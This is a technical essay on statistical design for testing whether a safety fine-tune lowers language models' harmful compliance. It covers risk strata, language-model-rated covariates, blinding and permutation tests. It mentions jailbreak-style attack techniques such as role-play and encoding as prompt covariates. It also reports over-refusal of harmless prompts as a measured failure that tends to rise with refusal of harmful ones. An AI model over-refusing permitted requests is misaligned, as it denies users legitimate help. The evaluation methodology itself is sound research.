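Under this formula, a risk score can fail for a newer model because prompts differ in discrimination. For example, if two prompts have equal difficulty (b = 0) but discriminations of 3 and 0.5, an unsafe model with θ = −1 complies with the first 95% of the time and the second 62% of the time. A safer model with θ = 1 complies 5% and 38% of the time. A score built from unsafe models would therefore rank the first prompt as riskier, even though the second is about eight times as risky for the safer model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so a difference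 this large is realistic.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that these numbers are specific to the models tested and are not intrinsic properties of the prompts. They also found that 67 of 77 models answered safely more than 95% of the time on 1,000 adversarial prompts from Anthropic. An evaluator comparing two such models on those prompts would have fewer than 50 harmful answers from each to spread across all the strata, so even a good risk score could add little.

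No one knows how quickly a score goes out of date. Both teams tested their methods on models held out at random, not on models released later. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results do not show that the same prompts will remain informative for future models. Evaluators can check whether a score still works by testing it on a recent model outside the comparison. A score belongs on the list only if harmful compliance rises with it on that model.

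The estimates also require results from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating prompts in one half and re-estimated those prompts' discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, the prompts kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%. An evaluator with results from only a dozen earlier models is probably better off using the share of those models that complied with each prompt.

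Harmless prompts need a separate score, based on how many earlier models refused them. In the same study, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of over-refusal, with correlations of about −0.7. A single "safety" score would mix two outcomes that often move in opposite directions.

### Covariates produced by a language model

New prompts have no earlier results, so an evaluator can have a language model read each one and either predict the outcome or rate qualities that might affect it, such as how believable a cover story is. Researchers have recently tried both approaches in randomised experiments on people and scientific papers.

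*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) adds the predictions to an ordinary regression. This reduces the variance of the estimated effect by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between prediction and outcome, as with the prognostic scores for survival trials. Useless predictions therefore do no harm in a reasonably large sample, but weak ones help very little. A correlation of 0.37 cuts the variance by about 14%, and one of 0.13 by less than 2%.

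Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, first asked a model whether each of 1,003 defendants would reoffend. It predicted that none would, so the answers were useless as a covariate. They then showed it two defendants at a time, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and counted how often it chose each one. Because the model chose the first defendant slightly more often, they asked about every pair in both orders.

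| Experiment | Source | What the model judged | Cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-energy survey, 600 people | Arbour and colleagues | Each person's choice | 13.7% |
| Organ-donation survey, 600 people | Arbour and colleagues | Each person's choice | 2.1% |
| Marketing e-mail, 42,613 customers | Arbour and colleagues | Chance of a website visit | 1.1% |
| Search ranking, 5,000 users | Arbour and colleagues | Chance of a successful conversion | 1.3% |
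| Open access, 393 papers in *Science* | Lowe and colleagues | Citations and ten qualities, in pairs | Almost a third |
| Algebra course, 19,053 students | Lowe and colleagues | Exam scores, in pairs | 3% |
| Court sentencing, 1,003 defendants | Lowe and colleagues | Reoffending, in pairs | None |

Precision improved for all five journals, and the gain was largest for *Science*, where it was equivalent to having nearly 50% more papers. Asking about ten qualities, including writing quality and the importance of the contribution, helped more than asking directly about citations, and doing both helped most. This suggests asking about several features of a prompt as well as whether a model would comply with it.

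The language model added little where researchers already had good data. In the search experiment, users' earlier conversions cut the variance by 15.5%, and adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 16.4%. In the e-mail experiment, a simple regression on eight customer characteristics cut the variance by 2.9%, compared with 1.1% for the model. The defendants' records predicted reoffending poorly, and the model relied mainly on past arrests and convictions, which did not predict reoffending in that sample.

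How researchers ask for the prediction also affects how useful it is. In the e-mail experiment, Arbour and colleagues tried yes-or-no answers, the probabilities the model assigned to those answers, and repeated random draws. All three methods gave overconfident predictions and no useful gain. Only asking for a number from 0 to 100 produced the 1.1% gain. Yet the answer probabilities had worked well in the green-energy survey, so an evaluator cannot assume that a method that works on one task will work on another.

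None of these experiments used prompts as units. The largest gain came from abstracts, which is encouraging because prompts are also text, but the gains in precision should be smaller when both models answer the same prompts. The ratings may still be useful for sorting prompts by risk.

A rating is a valid covariate only if the outcomes of the comparison cannot influence it. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, simulated trials of a depression app and gave a language model examples that included outcomes from the same trial. Using the resulting predictions as ordinary covariates biased the estimated treatment effect, and the bias grew with the number of examples. Predictions made without examples did not cause this bias. An evaluator who wants to include examples should therefore take them from other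 models' results. Ruan and colleagues also offer a corrected method that can use examples from the same trial, but it is more complicated and requires splitting the sample.

Lowe and colleagues warn that outcomes can also leak into the ratings through the rating model's training data. If that data included the base model's published results on a benchmark, the model's ratings of those prompts may partly reflect those results. Choosing a rating model older than both compared models avoids this. The tuned model should never rate the prompts, since the fine-tune could have changed its ratings.

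Arbour and colleagues add that researchers can hunt for a significant result by repeatedly changing the instructions. The plan should therefore name the rating model's exact version and give the full instructions. Evaluators can still test different wordings beforehand on prompts outside the comparison.

### When characteristics travel together

Even valid covariates can mislead if they are correlated. Suppose 80 of 100 Korean prompts use role-play, but only 20 of 100 English prompts do. In both languages, the fine-tune lowers harmful compliance by 40 percentage points on role-play prompts and by 5 on the others. The measured reduction is 33 points in Korean and 12 in English, although language itself does not change the effect.

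Risk strata can still work with correlated covariates, because they only need to predict the outcome. But if language and role-play are correlated, an algorithm might keep language and drop role-play. Readers could then mistake results from a stratum of mostly Korean prompts for evidence about the effect of Korean.

After a safe first answer in TAF-MED, models later gave unsafe guidance in 78.7% of conversations written to obtain the name of a drug or drug class, but in 48.8% of those about getting medicine from a pharmacy. The type of follow-up question seemed to matter even more. Replies were unsafe 79.9% of the time when the user's second message mentioned what someone with similar symptoms had taken, and 21.5% of the time when it asked what to get at a pharmacy. If the pharmacy conversations also used the pharmacy question more often, the two gaps may partly be the same difference counted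 twice.

Jamil and Schmitt call these results descriptive because they did not randomise severity, patient context, the type of guidance sought and the type of follow-up independently of one another. They did balance some totals. Each of the ten groups of medical conditions has 20 serious, 20 critical and 10 life-threatening cases, so results for dental abscesses and infant fevers cannot differ just because one group has more life-threatening cases. But severity and type of follow-up may still vary together within each group.

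A factorial prompt set avoids the problem by including every combination of the chosen characteristics equally often. An evaluator could write 50 requests in four languages, with three attack techniques and in one-turn and three-turn versions, for a total of 50 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 prompts. Every language then has the same requests and the same share of role-play. In the Korean and English example, half of the prompts in each language would use role-play, and the measured reduction would be 22.5 points in both. The 60-language test by Neuwinger and colleagues already does this for language.

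The 24 versions of a request in a factorial set are not independent prompts, so the analysis has to group them by request. Hazard category cannot vary within a request, since a request about fraud remains about fraud in every language. Some combinations will sound unnatural, and the equal proportions will not match real use. If 24 versions are too many, the evaluator can draw a few combinations at random for each request, which keeps the characteristics unrelated on average.

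### A specimen covariate list

This list is for a fine-tune that is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and is tested on scripted harmful and harmless prompts. Every characteristic on it is final before either model answers a prompt. Length is that of the English original, because the same request can take very different numbers of characters in Korean and English.

| Covariate | Coding | Who assigns it | When it is frozen |
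|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard category | One of eight named categories, or "other" | Two people who see only the prompt; a third settles disagreements | When the third person has finished |
| Apparent intent | Benign, unclear or malicious | The same people, in the same way | When the third person has finished |
| Language | Language of the user's text | The prompt's author | When the prompt set closes |
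| Attack technique | None, role-play, encoding or other | The prompt's author | When the prompt set closes |
| User turns | One or three | The prompt's author | When the prompt set closes |
| Length | Number of words in the English original | A script | When the prompt set closes |
| Source dataset | Name and version | A script | When the prompt set closes |
| Earlier-model risk | Share of 20 named models that complied (harmful prompts) or refused (harmless prompts) | A script, using one fixed judge | After a check on a recent model outside the comparison |
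| Language-model rating | Share of pairs in which the rater picks this prompt as likelier to get a harmful answer (harmful prompts) or a refusal (harmless prompts) | A named older model, with fixed instructions and both orders | After one complete run, with no reruns to improve the ratings |

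## What blinding hides and why it protects the test

After finishing the covariate list, an evaluator still has to turn it into strata. The errors they can make at this stage depend on what they can see.

| Arrangement | What the analyst sees | What the analyst can do | What the analyst cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-blind | The prompts, their covariates and earlier models' scores | Form strata from any of these | Check whether the strata predict harmful compliance in this comparison |
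| Label-blind | The same, plus both models' scores on every prompt, without the models' names | Drop covariates that predict nothing, draw boundaries where the pooled rate changes, merge strata | Draw boundaries around the prompts where the tuned model did well |
| Open | Everything | Anything, including picking the strata with the best results | Rely on an ordinary p-value |

The best-known case for outcome-blind work concerns non-randomised studies. In *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, Rubin (2008) defines design as everything researchers do before they see any outcome data. He wants them to remove the outcomes from the dataset until the design is complete, but keep the treatment labels, which they need to find comparable groups. One of his examples compares death rates among men who smoke cigarettes and men who smoke cigars or pipes. The cigarette smokers were younger,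 so the analysis divides the men into nine age groups, within which the two kinds of smoker have similar ages, before using the death data. Averaged over the nine groups, the cigarette smokers' death rate was about 50% higher, whereas the undivided data lead to nearly the opposite conclusion.

Rubin also describes a US government comparison of two operations for breast cancer. The analysts removed the survival data and sorted the women into five groups by their estimated chance of getting each operation. If the women in a group who had different operations still differed in age or some other covariate, the analysts revised their model and checked again. They could repeat this as often as they liked without steering towards a result, because they couldn't see the survival data.

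Prompts don't need this balancing when both models answer all of them. An outcome-blind evaluator can freeze the strata before running either model. Regardless of the fine-tune's effects, this protects against picking subgroups by their results, without anyone having to keep information secret. But the strata may fit badly, as the designers' original strata did in the ezetimibe trial.

5-STAR is label-blind. Applied to prompts, it would use the pooled outcome, the number of models (none, one or both) that complied with each prompt. A count of one marks a discordant prompt but does not show which model complied. The analyst can therefore see that 40 Korean prompts are discordant without knowing whether they count for or against the fine-tune. By contrast, the researchers who combined Gemini and Libra in ISIS-2 could see the treatment labels.

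### Posch and Proschan's argument

Posch and Proschan (2012), in *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*, show why using the outcomes need not spoil the test. They consider trials in which something goes wrong late, such as a main outcome that turns out to be unreliable. They argue that trialists can still change the outcome or the analysis if they do so before unblinding and then use a permutation test.

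A permutation test compares the observed result with the results of reshuffling the labels. Suppose a trial has six patients, and all three control patients die while all three treated patients survive. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six patients are treated, and only one gives a result this good, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the treatment has no effect on the outcomes. The labels then carry no information about who lived or died, so every possible assignment of labels is equally likely given the outcomes.
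2. Before unblinding, the analysts look at some data and choose an outcome, a set of strata or a test. If the treatment has no effect on these data either, then seeing them leaves every assignment as likely as before.
3. Given what the analysts saw and chose, a permutation test at the 5% level therefore gives a false positive at most 5% of the time.
4. The same limit applies to everything they might have seen and every choice they might have made, so it also applies on average over all of them.

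The choice does not have to be planned, because the third step holds for the choice the analysts actually made. Nobody needs to know what they would have done with different data. By contrast, analysts who see a nearly significant treatment effect and then recruit more patients give themselves a second attempt at significance. Their chance of a false positive would have been zero if they had stopped, and recruiting more patients raises it above zero.

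Posch and Proschan illustrate the permitted choices with a trial of diets for high blood pressure. Its investigators had debated whether to use systolic or diastolic pressure as the main outcome. They could have waited until the end and chosen whichever varied less in the pooled data. They could also have switched to a rank-based test after finding outliers. If the outcome had been a rise of at least 10 mmHg, they could have lowered the threshold to 5 mmHg after finding that too few people in the whole trial had such a rise for any result to be significant.

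If the original plan named a test other than the permutation test, it leaves a small loophole. An analyst could keep the planned test whenever the pooled data made a false positive more likely than 5%, and switch to a permutation test otherwise. Posch and Proschan consider the gain from switching this way minuscule in large trials, where the usual tests and the permutation test give nearly the same results. Glimm and Läuter (2013), in *Some Notes on Blinded Sample Size Re-Estimation*, measured the error in a related case, where analysts use the pooled variance to decide whether to collect more data. When they started with two observations and sometimes added two more, an ordinary t-test at the 5% level gave false positives 5.42% of the time. When they started with five and sometimes added five more, the rate was 5.08%. A permutation test that randomly flips the sign of each observation eliminates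 the error.

Simulations of blinded choices agree with the theory, including those that Mehrotra and Marceau West ran for 5-STAR. *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints* (Bofill Roig, Gómez Melis and colleagues, 2022) studies trials that choose between two yes-or-no outcomes, either the more important of two events alone or the occurrence of at least one of them. A fixed rule selects whichever outcome seems to need fewer patients. With 100,000 simulated trials in each of many scenarios, the type I error rate stayed at 5% when the rule used pooled data. It rose when the rule used unblinded estimates of the control group's event rates and of the correlation between the events, even though the rule did not use the measured treatment effect. Using unblinded estimates added little or no power.

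### The same argument for prompts

With two models and one set of prompts, the argument becomes simpler. Suppose the base model complies with a particular prompt with probability p. Under the strong null hypothesis, the fine-tune changes nothing in the distribution of responses to any prompt, so the tuned model also complies with probability p. If the evaluator samples the two responses independently, then

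P(only the base model complies) = p(1 − p)

P(only the tuned model complies) = (1 − p)p.

If both models have the same probability p of complying with a prompt and exactly one complied, it is equally likely to have been either. This holds whether the prompt almost always gets a harmful answer or almost never does, so the evaluator does not need to know p.

A discordant prompt favours the tuned model when only the base model complied. Under the strong null, which model each discordant prompt favours is a fair coin flip, and the pooled outcomes don't show the result. An analyst can therefore use those outcomes to group the prompts in any way, and the flips within each group remain fair. Glimm and Läuter's sign flips work the same way, because the pooled data contain the size of each difference and the test concerns only its sign.

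Suppose a stratum built from pooled outcomes contains ten discordant prompts, and nine of them favour the tuned model. Under the null hypothesis, each prompt is equally likely to favour either model, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Nine prompts favour the tuned model in ten of these outcomes, and all ten do in one, so the one-sided p-value is 11/1,024, or about 0.011.

Suppose a fine-tune has no effect, and each of ten languages has ten discordant prompts. A label-blind analyst who picks one language based on its pooled compliance rate has a 1.1% chance of finding nine or more prompts in favour of the tuned model. An analyst who can see the labels and picks the best language has about a 10% chance. The label-blind analyst would face the same 10% chance if they tested all ten languages after unblinding and reported the best one, because blinding only protects choices made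 before the labels are revealed.

The protection also holds for the part of a prompt set that the fine-tune doesn't affect. If the fine-tune works in English and changes nothing in Korean, the assignment of labels to Korean outcomes is still a fair coin flip, whatever the pooled outcomes are in either language. Grouping prompts without seeing the labels therefore adds no false positives in a stratum where every prompt is unaffected.

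Pooled outcomes can also show that a planned test cannot reach significance. If a stratum has only four discordant prompts, the p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, even when all four favour the predicted fine-tune. A label-blind analyst can notice this and merge the stratum with a neighbour, much as the diet investigators could have lowered their threshold.

Because the test ignores every prompt on which the models agreed, a nine-to-one split among ten discordant prompts gives the same p-value whether the set has 20 prompts or 1,000. In the larger set, however, that split means harmful compliance fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Posch and Proschan give a similar warning about crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments. If 80% of patients do equally well on both, adding patients to regain power may only establish an effect too small to matter.

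### No one randomised the prompts

In a clinical trial, the labels are random because someone assigned them at random. Statisticians reserve the name randomisation test for tests that rely on this physical act. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) contrasts them with permutation tests, which usually rely on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the labels would leave the probabilities unchanged. In *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, Hemerik and Goeman (2019) point out that Ronald Fisher's famous early tea-tasting experiment used a randomisation test. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first, and Fisher's calculation works because the experimenter puts the cups in random order.

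Nobody can do the same with a safety fine-tune, since both models answer every prompt. The fair coins come instead from the hypothesis that the models behave identically and from the way the evaluator samples the responses. Hemerik and Goeman add that the set of reshufflings in a permutation test must form a group, which means roughly that combining or undoing any of them gives another one in the set. Swapping the two models' labels on any selection of prompts meets this condition, because two rounds of swaps have the same effect as a single round on some other selection, and repeating a swap undoes it.

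*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies the strong null to a practical question, whether a company's paid service is running the model it advertises. The test compares responses from the service with responses from a trusted copy, and both must use the same decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. A comparison of fine-tunes also needs matching settings. If the tuned model ran at a lower temperature, which makes responses less varied, the coins could be unfair even if the training had done nothing. A judge who knew the models' names and favoured one would have the same effect.

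Each response should also use its own random draws. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare two distributions from checks that give both systems the same random seed. With a shared seed, or if both models always choose the most likely next word, two identical models should produce identical responses, apart from small numerical errors. The test would still be valid but hardly needed, because there would be almost no discordant prompts under the strong null, and a handful would be enough to show that the models differ.

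### When only the average effect is zero

The strong null can be false even when the average doesn't change, because a fine-tune could make some prompts safer and others riskier. *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses* (2019) calls a claim about only some aspect of the data, such as an average, a weak null hypothesis. Tests based on reshuffling are generally not exact for weak nulls, although many become accurate in large samples.

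Pooled outcomes can make the problem worse. Suppose the fine-tune lowers harmful compliance from 40% to 20% on 1,000 role-play prompts and raises it from 10% to 30% on 1,000 others. Both models comply with 25% of the prompts overall. The pooled rates are 30% for role-play prompts and 20% for the others, so a label-blind analyst could call the role-play prompts the high-risk stratum and decide to test only those. About 320 discordant prompts would favour the tuned model and 120 the base model, which is overwhelming evidence of a real effect on role-play prompts. But it would still be false to claim that the fine-tune reduces harmful compliance in general, even though the analyst never saw a label.

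Testing several versions of the same request can cause a more ordinary failure. Suppose a fine-tune improves a model's responses to half of all harmful requests and worsens its responses to the other half by the same amount. The evaluator tests two requests, each in many languages, and each request has five discordant versions that all go the same way. One time in four, the fine-tune improves responses to both requests. All ten discordant prompts then favour the tuned model, and a test that treats them as independent gives p = 1/1,024. An evaluator who relied on this result would wrongly infer an average improvement in a quarter of such evaluations.

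Under the strong null, by contrast, the ten coins are separate even if the prompts are translations of each other, because the evaluator sampled each response independently. An evaluator needs to group prompts by request to draw conclusions about the average effect on other requests. One who tests only the strong null can skip this grouping, but can then conclude only that the fine-tune changed something.

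### The drug level in the blood

Posch and Proschan also show how someone could abuse their result. In their example, an unscrupulous investigator in an HIV trial examines three outcomes without the treatment labels: deaths, serious AIDS events and the level of the experimental drug in each patient's blood. The drug levels reveal who received the drug, so the investigator can work out whether deaths or AIDS events show the stronger effect and make that the main outcome. If the drug affects neither and the two are independent, picking the better one raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to almost 10%.

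The theorem still holds, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Its second step assumes that the treatment has no effect on any of the data used to make the choice, so a significant result shows only that the treatment affects *at least one* of the outcomes the investigator examined. This was already known, because taking a drug raises its level in the blood. Posch and Proschan think a useless conclusion is fitting for someone who uses the trick, but regret that an honest investigator who looked at several outcomes can claim no more.

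They found one exception: if the investigator examines only two outcomes, and both are complete for every patient, choosing between them does not inflate the type I error rate. When the treatment affects neither outcome, the main theorem applies. When it affects only one, a false positive occurs only if the investigator chooses the other and it is significant by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. When it affects both, a false positive is impossible. An evaluator with two scores for every response, such as harmful compliance and the amount of harmful detail, could therefore use pooled data to choose the main outcome.

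Missing scores remove this guarantee, because the pattern of missing data counts as a third variable. If a filter or a failed judge affects one model more than the other, the gaps help to identify that model. Missing scores are common enough to matter. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and a safety filter blocked 2% of the requests.

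The exception also covers only the choice between outcomes. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* (Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr, 2015) considers analysts who see two blinded outcomes midway through a trial and then choose how many more patients to recruit. The treatment affects the secondary outcome but not the primary one. In the worst case, the type I error rate rose from 2.5% to 6.2%, as high as if the analysts had seen the labels. Some inflation was possible even when the two outcomes were uncorrelated, because the secondary outcome still helped to show which treatment each patient had received.

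One of their examples uses fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug. Earlier studies had shown that it cuts the average count of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from about 1.8 to 0.55 billion per litre. The difference is four times the typical variation between patients, so the blood count nearly unblinds the trial. Under the worst possible rule, the type I error rate could reach 5.4% to 5.9%. Limiting the number of extra patients reduced this to about 3.6%. These are upper limits, and real analysts would be unlikely to find and follow the worst rule. But they show that a blinded variable can be nearly as informative as the treatment label when people know from earlier work how the treatment affects it.

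Żebrowska and colleagues also found that the inflation was greatest when the trial randomised patients in blocks of two, one in each arm. The analyst can then judge which of the two looks more like a treated patient. In a comparison of two models, every prompt is a block of this kind, with one response from each model.

Averages and correlations can also leak information about treatment effects. In the HIV example, the investigator could look only at the pooled correlations between the drug level and each of the other two outcomes. These correlations identify no patient, but they are enough to show which outcome has the stronger apparent effect. The ICH's E9 guideline says that decisions made blind "will generally introduce less potential for bias", not that they introduce none.

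### Refusal style identifies the tuned model

The way a model words its refusals is the nearest equivalent of the drug level. An analyst who recognises that wording on a discordant prompt knows which model refused, and so which model the prompt favours.

Safety training tends to create such wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes training examples that pair a stock refusal statement with an explanation. One experiment replaced the stock statement with 15 variants, such as "That's not something I can provide guidance on". This makes the tuned model harder to spot than a single sentence would, but a developer who wrote the variants knows what to look for. Li and colleagues found systematic differences between models in how they justify and phrase refusals. Such features are also easy to extract automatically. Their judge model agreed with human labels in 97% of cases on whether a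 refusal contained an apology.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well a classifier can tell which model wrote a text. They trained it on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on new ones.

| Task | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after all its post-training | 96.8% | 50% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
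| Four instruction-tuned models from different developers | 96.3% | 25% |
| One model with two different sampling methods | At most 59.6% | 50% |

The first row overstates the risk for most safety fine-tunes, because it compares a model trained only on raw text with one trained to follow instructions. A fine-tune that changes only refusals would leave most other responses largely unchanged. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, which a label-blind analyst should not have. But evaluators have to worry mainly about refusals, where a safety fine-tune is likely to leave the clearest traces. Among models from different developers, the first token alone (a word or part of one) was enough for about 50% accuracy.

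Disguising the text would probably not help much. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the responses, and shuffling the words barely reduced it.

If a fine-tune changes how a model refuses but not how often, the harmful-compliance scores satisfy the null hypothesis. An analyst who sees only those scores can choose strata safely, but one who reads the responses can use the wording to work out which model won each discordant prompt, then group the favourable languages into one stratum. A significant result would then show only that the fine-tune changed either harmful compliance or the wording of refusals, and everyone already knew that the wording had changed.

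The strong null therefore has to cover everything the analyst sees. The null is almost certainly false for any safety fine-tune if the analyst sees the responses. When the analyst sees only a count of zero, one or two for each prompt, the null is just that the fine-tune doesn't change the probability of harmful compliance on any prompt. The analyst needs only those counts and the baseline covariates to form risk strata. Extra columns for response length, helpfulness or the judge's confidence add little to the strata and could identify the tuned model.

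### Known base-model scores can undo the blind

Even bare counts fail to blind an analyst who already knows one model's result on each prompt. Developers often test the base model first, and many benchmarks publish results prompt by prompt. If the comparison reuses those responses, the analyst can unblind it completely by subtracting the base model's score from the pooled outcome, which takes one spreadsheet formula. For example, a count of one on a prompt where the base model complied means that the tuned model refused.

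An analyst who sees only pooled compliance rates can use published averages to unblind whole groups. In the 60-language test by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo's base model complied with 38.6% of the harmful Korean prompts. If the pooled rate was 20.7%, the analyst could double it and subtract 38.6 to get the tuned model's rate of 2.8%. In Amharic, a pooled rate of 14.45% and a base rate of 5.8% give a tuned rate of 23.1%. The analyst would then know that Amharic was the only language in which the fine-tune seemed to do harm, and could hide this by merging Amharic into a larger stratum. The calculation assumes that the judge scored the same number of responses from each model, but a small imbalance would hardly change the result.

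Most of this problem goes away if the evaluator runs the base model again for the comparison, with fresh random draws. The analyst may know from earlier runs that the base model complies with a certain prompt 90% of the time. Under the strong null, the tuned model does so as well, and a discordant result is still equally likely to favour either model. The old scores then help predict the prompt's risk, but not the direction of the new difference. Rerunning the model does not help if it always picks the most likely word, because it will give the same answers again.

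The order in which results arrive can also reveal which model produced them. If the base model finishes its run first, an early look at the "pooled" scores shows the base model alone. Posch and Proschan describe a small trial in which the first three patients all have bad outcomes and the analysts know that all three are controls. The analysts can then decide how many more patients to recruit after seeing results from only one side of the comparison. A trial can correct for this by reshuffling labels separately among patients seen before the decision and those seen after it. Evaluators can avoid the problem more easily by releasing the two scores for a prompt only when both are ready.

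A fixed algorithm further reduces the opportunities. Żebrowska and colleagues stress that the established blinded methods control the error rate only when trialists follow a binding rule, not when the plan merely allows blinded changes. In a comparison on prompts, an algorithm that reads only covariates and pooled counts cannot subtract one model's scores from those counts. But the evaluator has to choose the algorithm, its settings and the covariates before seeing any base-model scores that the comparison will reuse. Someone who has seen which prompts the base model failed can choose covariates that single them out.

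## Building risk strata without bias

5-STAR uses an elastic net to shorten the list of covariates, then a conditional inference tree to divide the patients into strata. Both algorithms need some changes to work on prompts, whose outcomes are yes or no.

### Shortening the list with an elastic net

An ordinary regression gives every covariate a coefficient, which measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. With 50 covariates, some coefficients will be large by chance. An elastic net guards against this by choosing the coefficients β₁ to βₚ that maximise

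fit − λ[ψ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|) + ((1 − ψ)/2)(β₁² + … + βₚ²)].

The fit measures how probable the coefficients make the observed outcomes. The rest of the objective penalizes large coefficients, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. A covariate gets a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

The number ψ, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of two penalties, one on the coefficients' absolute values and one on their squares. The absolute-value penalty can push a weak coefficient to zero, which removes the covariate. The squared penalty shrinks coefficients without removing them, but works better when covariates overlap. Suppose "uses role-play" and "names a fictional character" describe almost the same prompts, so that coefficients of 2 and 0 fit the data as well as 1 and 1. The absolute values add up to 2 in both cases, but the squares add up to 4 in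 the first and 2 in the second, so a mixed penalty is lower when both covariates are kept.

Mehrotra and Marceau West choose λ and ψ by cross-validation. They divide the patients at random into ten parts, fit the regression on nine, measure its prediction error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. They do this for 19 values of ψ, from 0.05 to 0.95, and keep the λ and ψ with the smallest error. A common alternative is the strongest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the minimum, which keeps fewer covariates. They prefer the minimum because it is less likely to discard a covariate that matters. This probably helps explain why the filter kept nine or ten covariates in their simulations when only three predicted survival.

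For prompts, the fit can come from logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. If yᵢ is the number of models that complied with prompt i (none, one or both) and pᵢ is the predicted chance of compliance, the fit is the sum over all prompts of

yᵢ log pᵢ + (2 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ).

This formula uses only the pooled count, so the analyst stays label-blind.

Cross-validation needs more care with prompts than with patients. If the Korean version of a request is in the nine parts used to fit the regression and the Thai version is in the tenth, the regression may predict the Thai result well only because it was fitted to the same request. All versions of a request should therefore go into the same part.

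The filter can also miss a covariate that matters only in combination with another. If role-play raises compliance by ten points on fraud prompts and lowers it by ten on an equal number of weapons prompts, its average effect is zero. The elastic net will probably drop role-play before the tree can split on it. An evaluator who expects such a combination can add it to the list as a separate covariate. Mehrotra and Marceau West also tried filtering with a random survival forest, which averages many trees and can pick up combinations. The forest performed about as well in early tests, but they chose the elastic net because it is simpler to compute.

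### Growing the strata with a tree

The conditional inference tree starts with all the patients in one group and then repeats four steps:

1. For each remaining covariate, test whether it is associated with the pooled outcomes.
2. Correct the p-values for the number of covariates tested.
3. If the smallest corrected p-value is below 0.10, split the group on that covariate. If the covariate has more than two values, choose the cut that separates the outcomes most.
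4. Apply the same steps to each new group, and stop when no covariate passes the test or a split would leave a group too small.

The first step uses a permutation test that shuffles the outcomes among the prompts. The test that compares the two models is different, because it swaps the model labels within each prompt. For example, if role-play prompts have a higher pooled compliance rate than the others, and only 5 in 1,000 shuffles produce a gap as large, the p-value is 0.005.

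With m covariates, the Šidák correction replaces each p-value p with 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, the chance of at least one p-value that small among m independent tests if no covariate is associated with the outcome. With ten covariates, role-play's p-value of 0.005 becomes 0.049 and the tree splits on it, but with 50 it becomes 0.22 and the tree does not. Filtering the list of covariates first therefore makes real differences easier to find.

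The corrected p-values are somewhat too small because the filter selected the ten covariates using the same outcomes. This matters less here than it would when comparing models, since a mistaken split adds an unnecessary stratum but doesn't produce a false claim about the fine-tune.

Splits in different branches of the tree can produce groups with nearly the same risk. To combine such groups, 5-STAR runs the tree a second time. It ranks the preliminary groups from highest to lowest risk and uses the rank as the only covariate, with a threshold of 0.20. For prompts, the pooled compliance rate can supply the ranking. If four preliminary groups have rates of 5%, 7%, 22% and 48%, the second run might merge the first two. It cannot merge the first and third without the second, because each cut separates higher-ranked groups from lower-ranked ones.

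A covariate with many categories can give a tree too many possible splits to check one by one. There are 511 ways to divide ten languages into two groups, but more than 500 million billion ways to divide 60. The evaluator can put the 60 languages in order beforehand, for example by how often earlier models complied in each, which leaves only 59 possible cuts.

A minimum group size of 40 also needs rethinking. If both models comply with 2% of the prompts in a group of 40, the evaluator can expect only one or two discordant prompts, but a one-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least five. A minimum number of discordant prompts would be more useful, and an analyst can apply it without the labels. When the set contains many versions of each request, the plan should also require a minimum number of distinct requests, since 40 prompts could be versions of only two.

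The permutation tests also need to account for the versions. All 24 versions of a fraud request share a hazard category and probably have similar results, so shuffling the 1,200 prompts one by one would treat 50 requests as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence about hazard categories. For covariates that are the same in every version, the test should shuffle whole requests, keeping each request's versions together.

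### Settings to fix in advance

The plan has to fix each of these settings before anyone sees a score.

| Setting | 5-STAR | A version for prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Pooled survival time | Number of models that complied: 0, 1 or 2 |
| Mix of penalties (ψ) | Best of 0.05, 0.10, …, 0.95 | The same |
| Strength of penalty (λ) | Smallest error in ten-part cross-validation | The same, with each request kept in one part |
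| First tree | Corrected p-value below 0.10 | The same, shuffling whole requests where necessary |
| Ranking for the second tree | Average survival up to a fixed time | Pooled compliance rate |
| Second tree | p-value below 0.20 | The same |
| Smallest group | For example, 40 patients | For example, 20 requests and ten discordant prompts |

The plan should also give the random seed, the software version and a rule for missing scores. If no covariate passes the filter, the natural rule is to treat all prompts as one stratum. Over-refusal needs a separate run on the harmless prompts, because different covariates may predict it.

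The algorithms are unlikely to recover the true risk groups exactly. In Mehrotra and Marceau West's simulations, where three covariates defined the true groups, the final strata used an average of 3.4 covariates. Including an irrelevant covariate reduces precision somewhat but does not bias the comparison towards either model.

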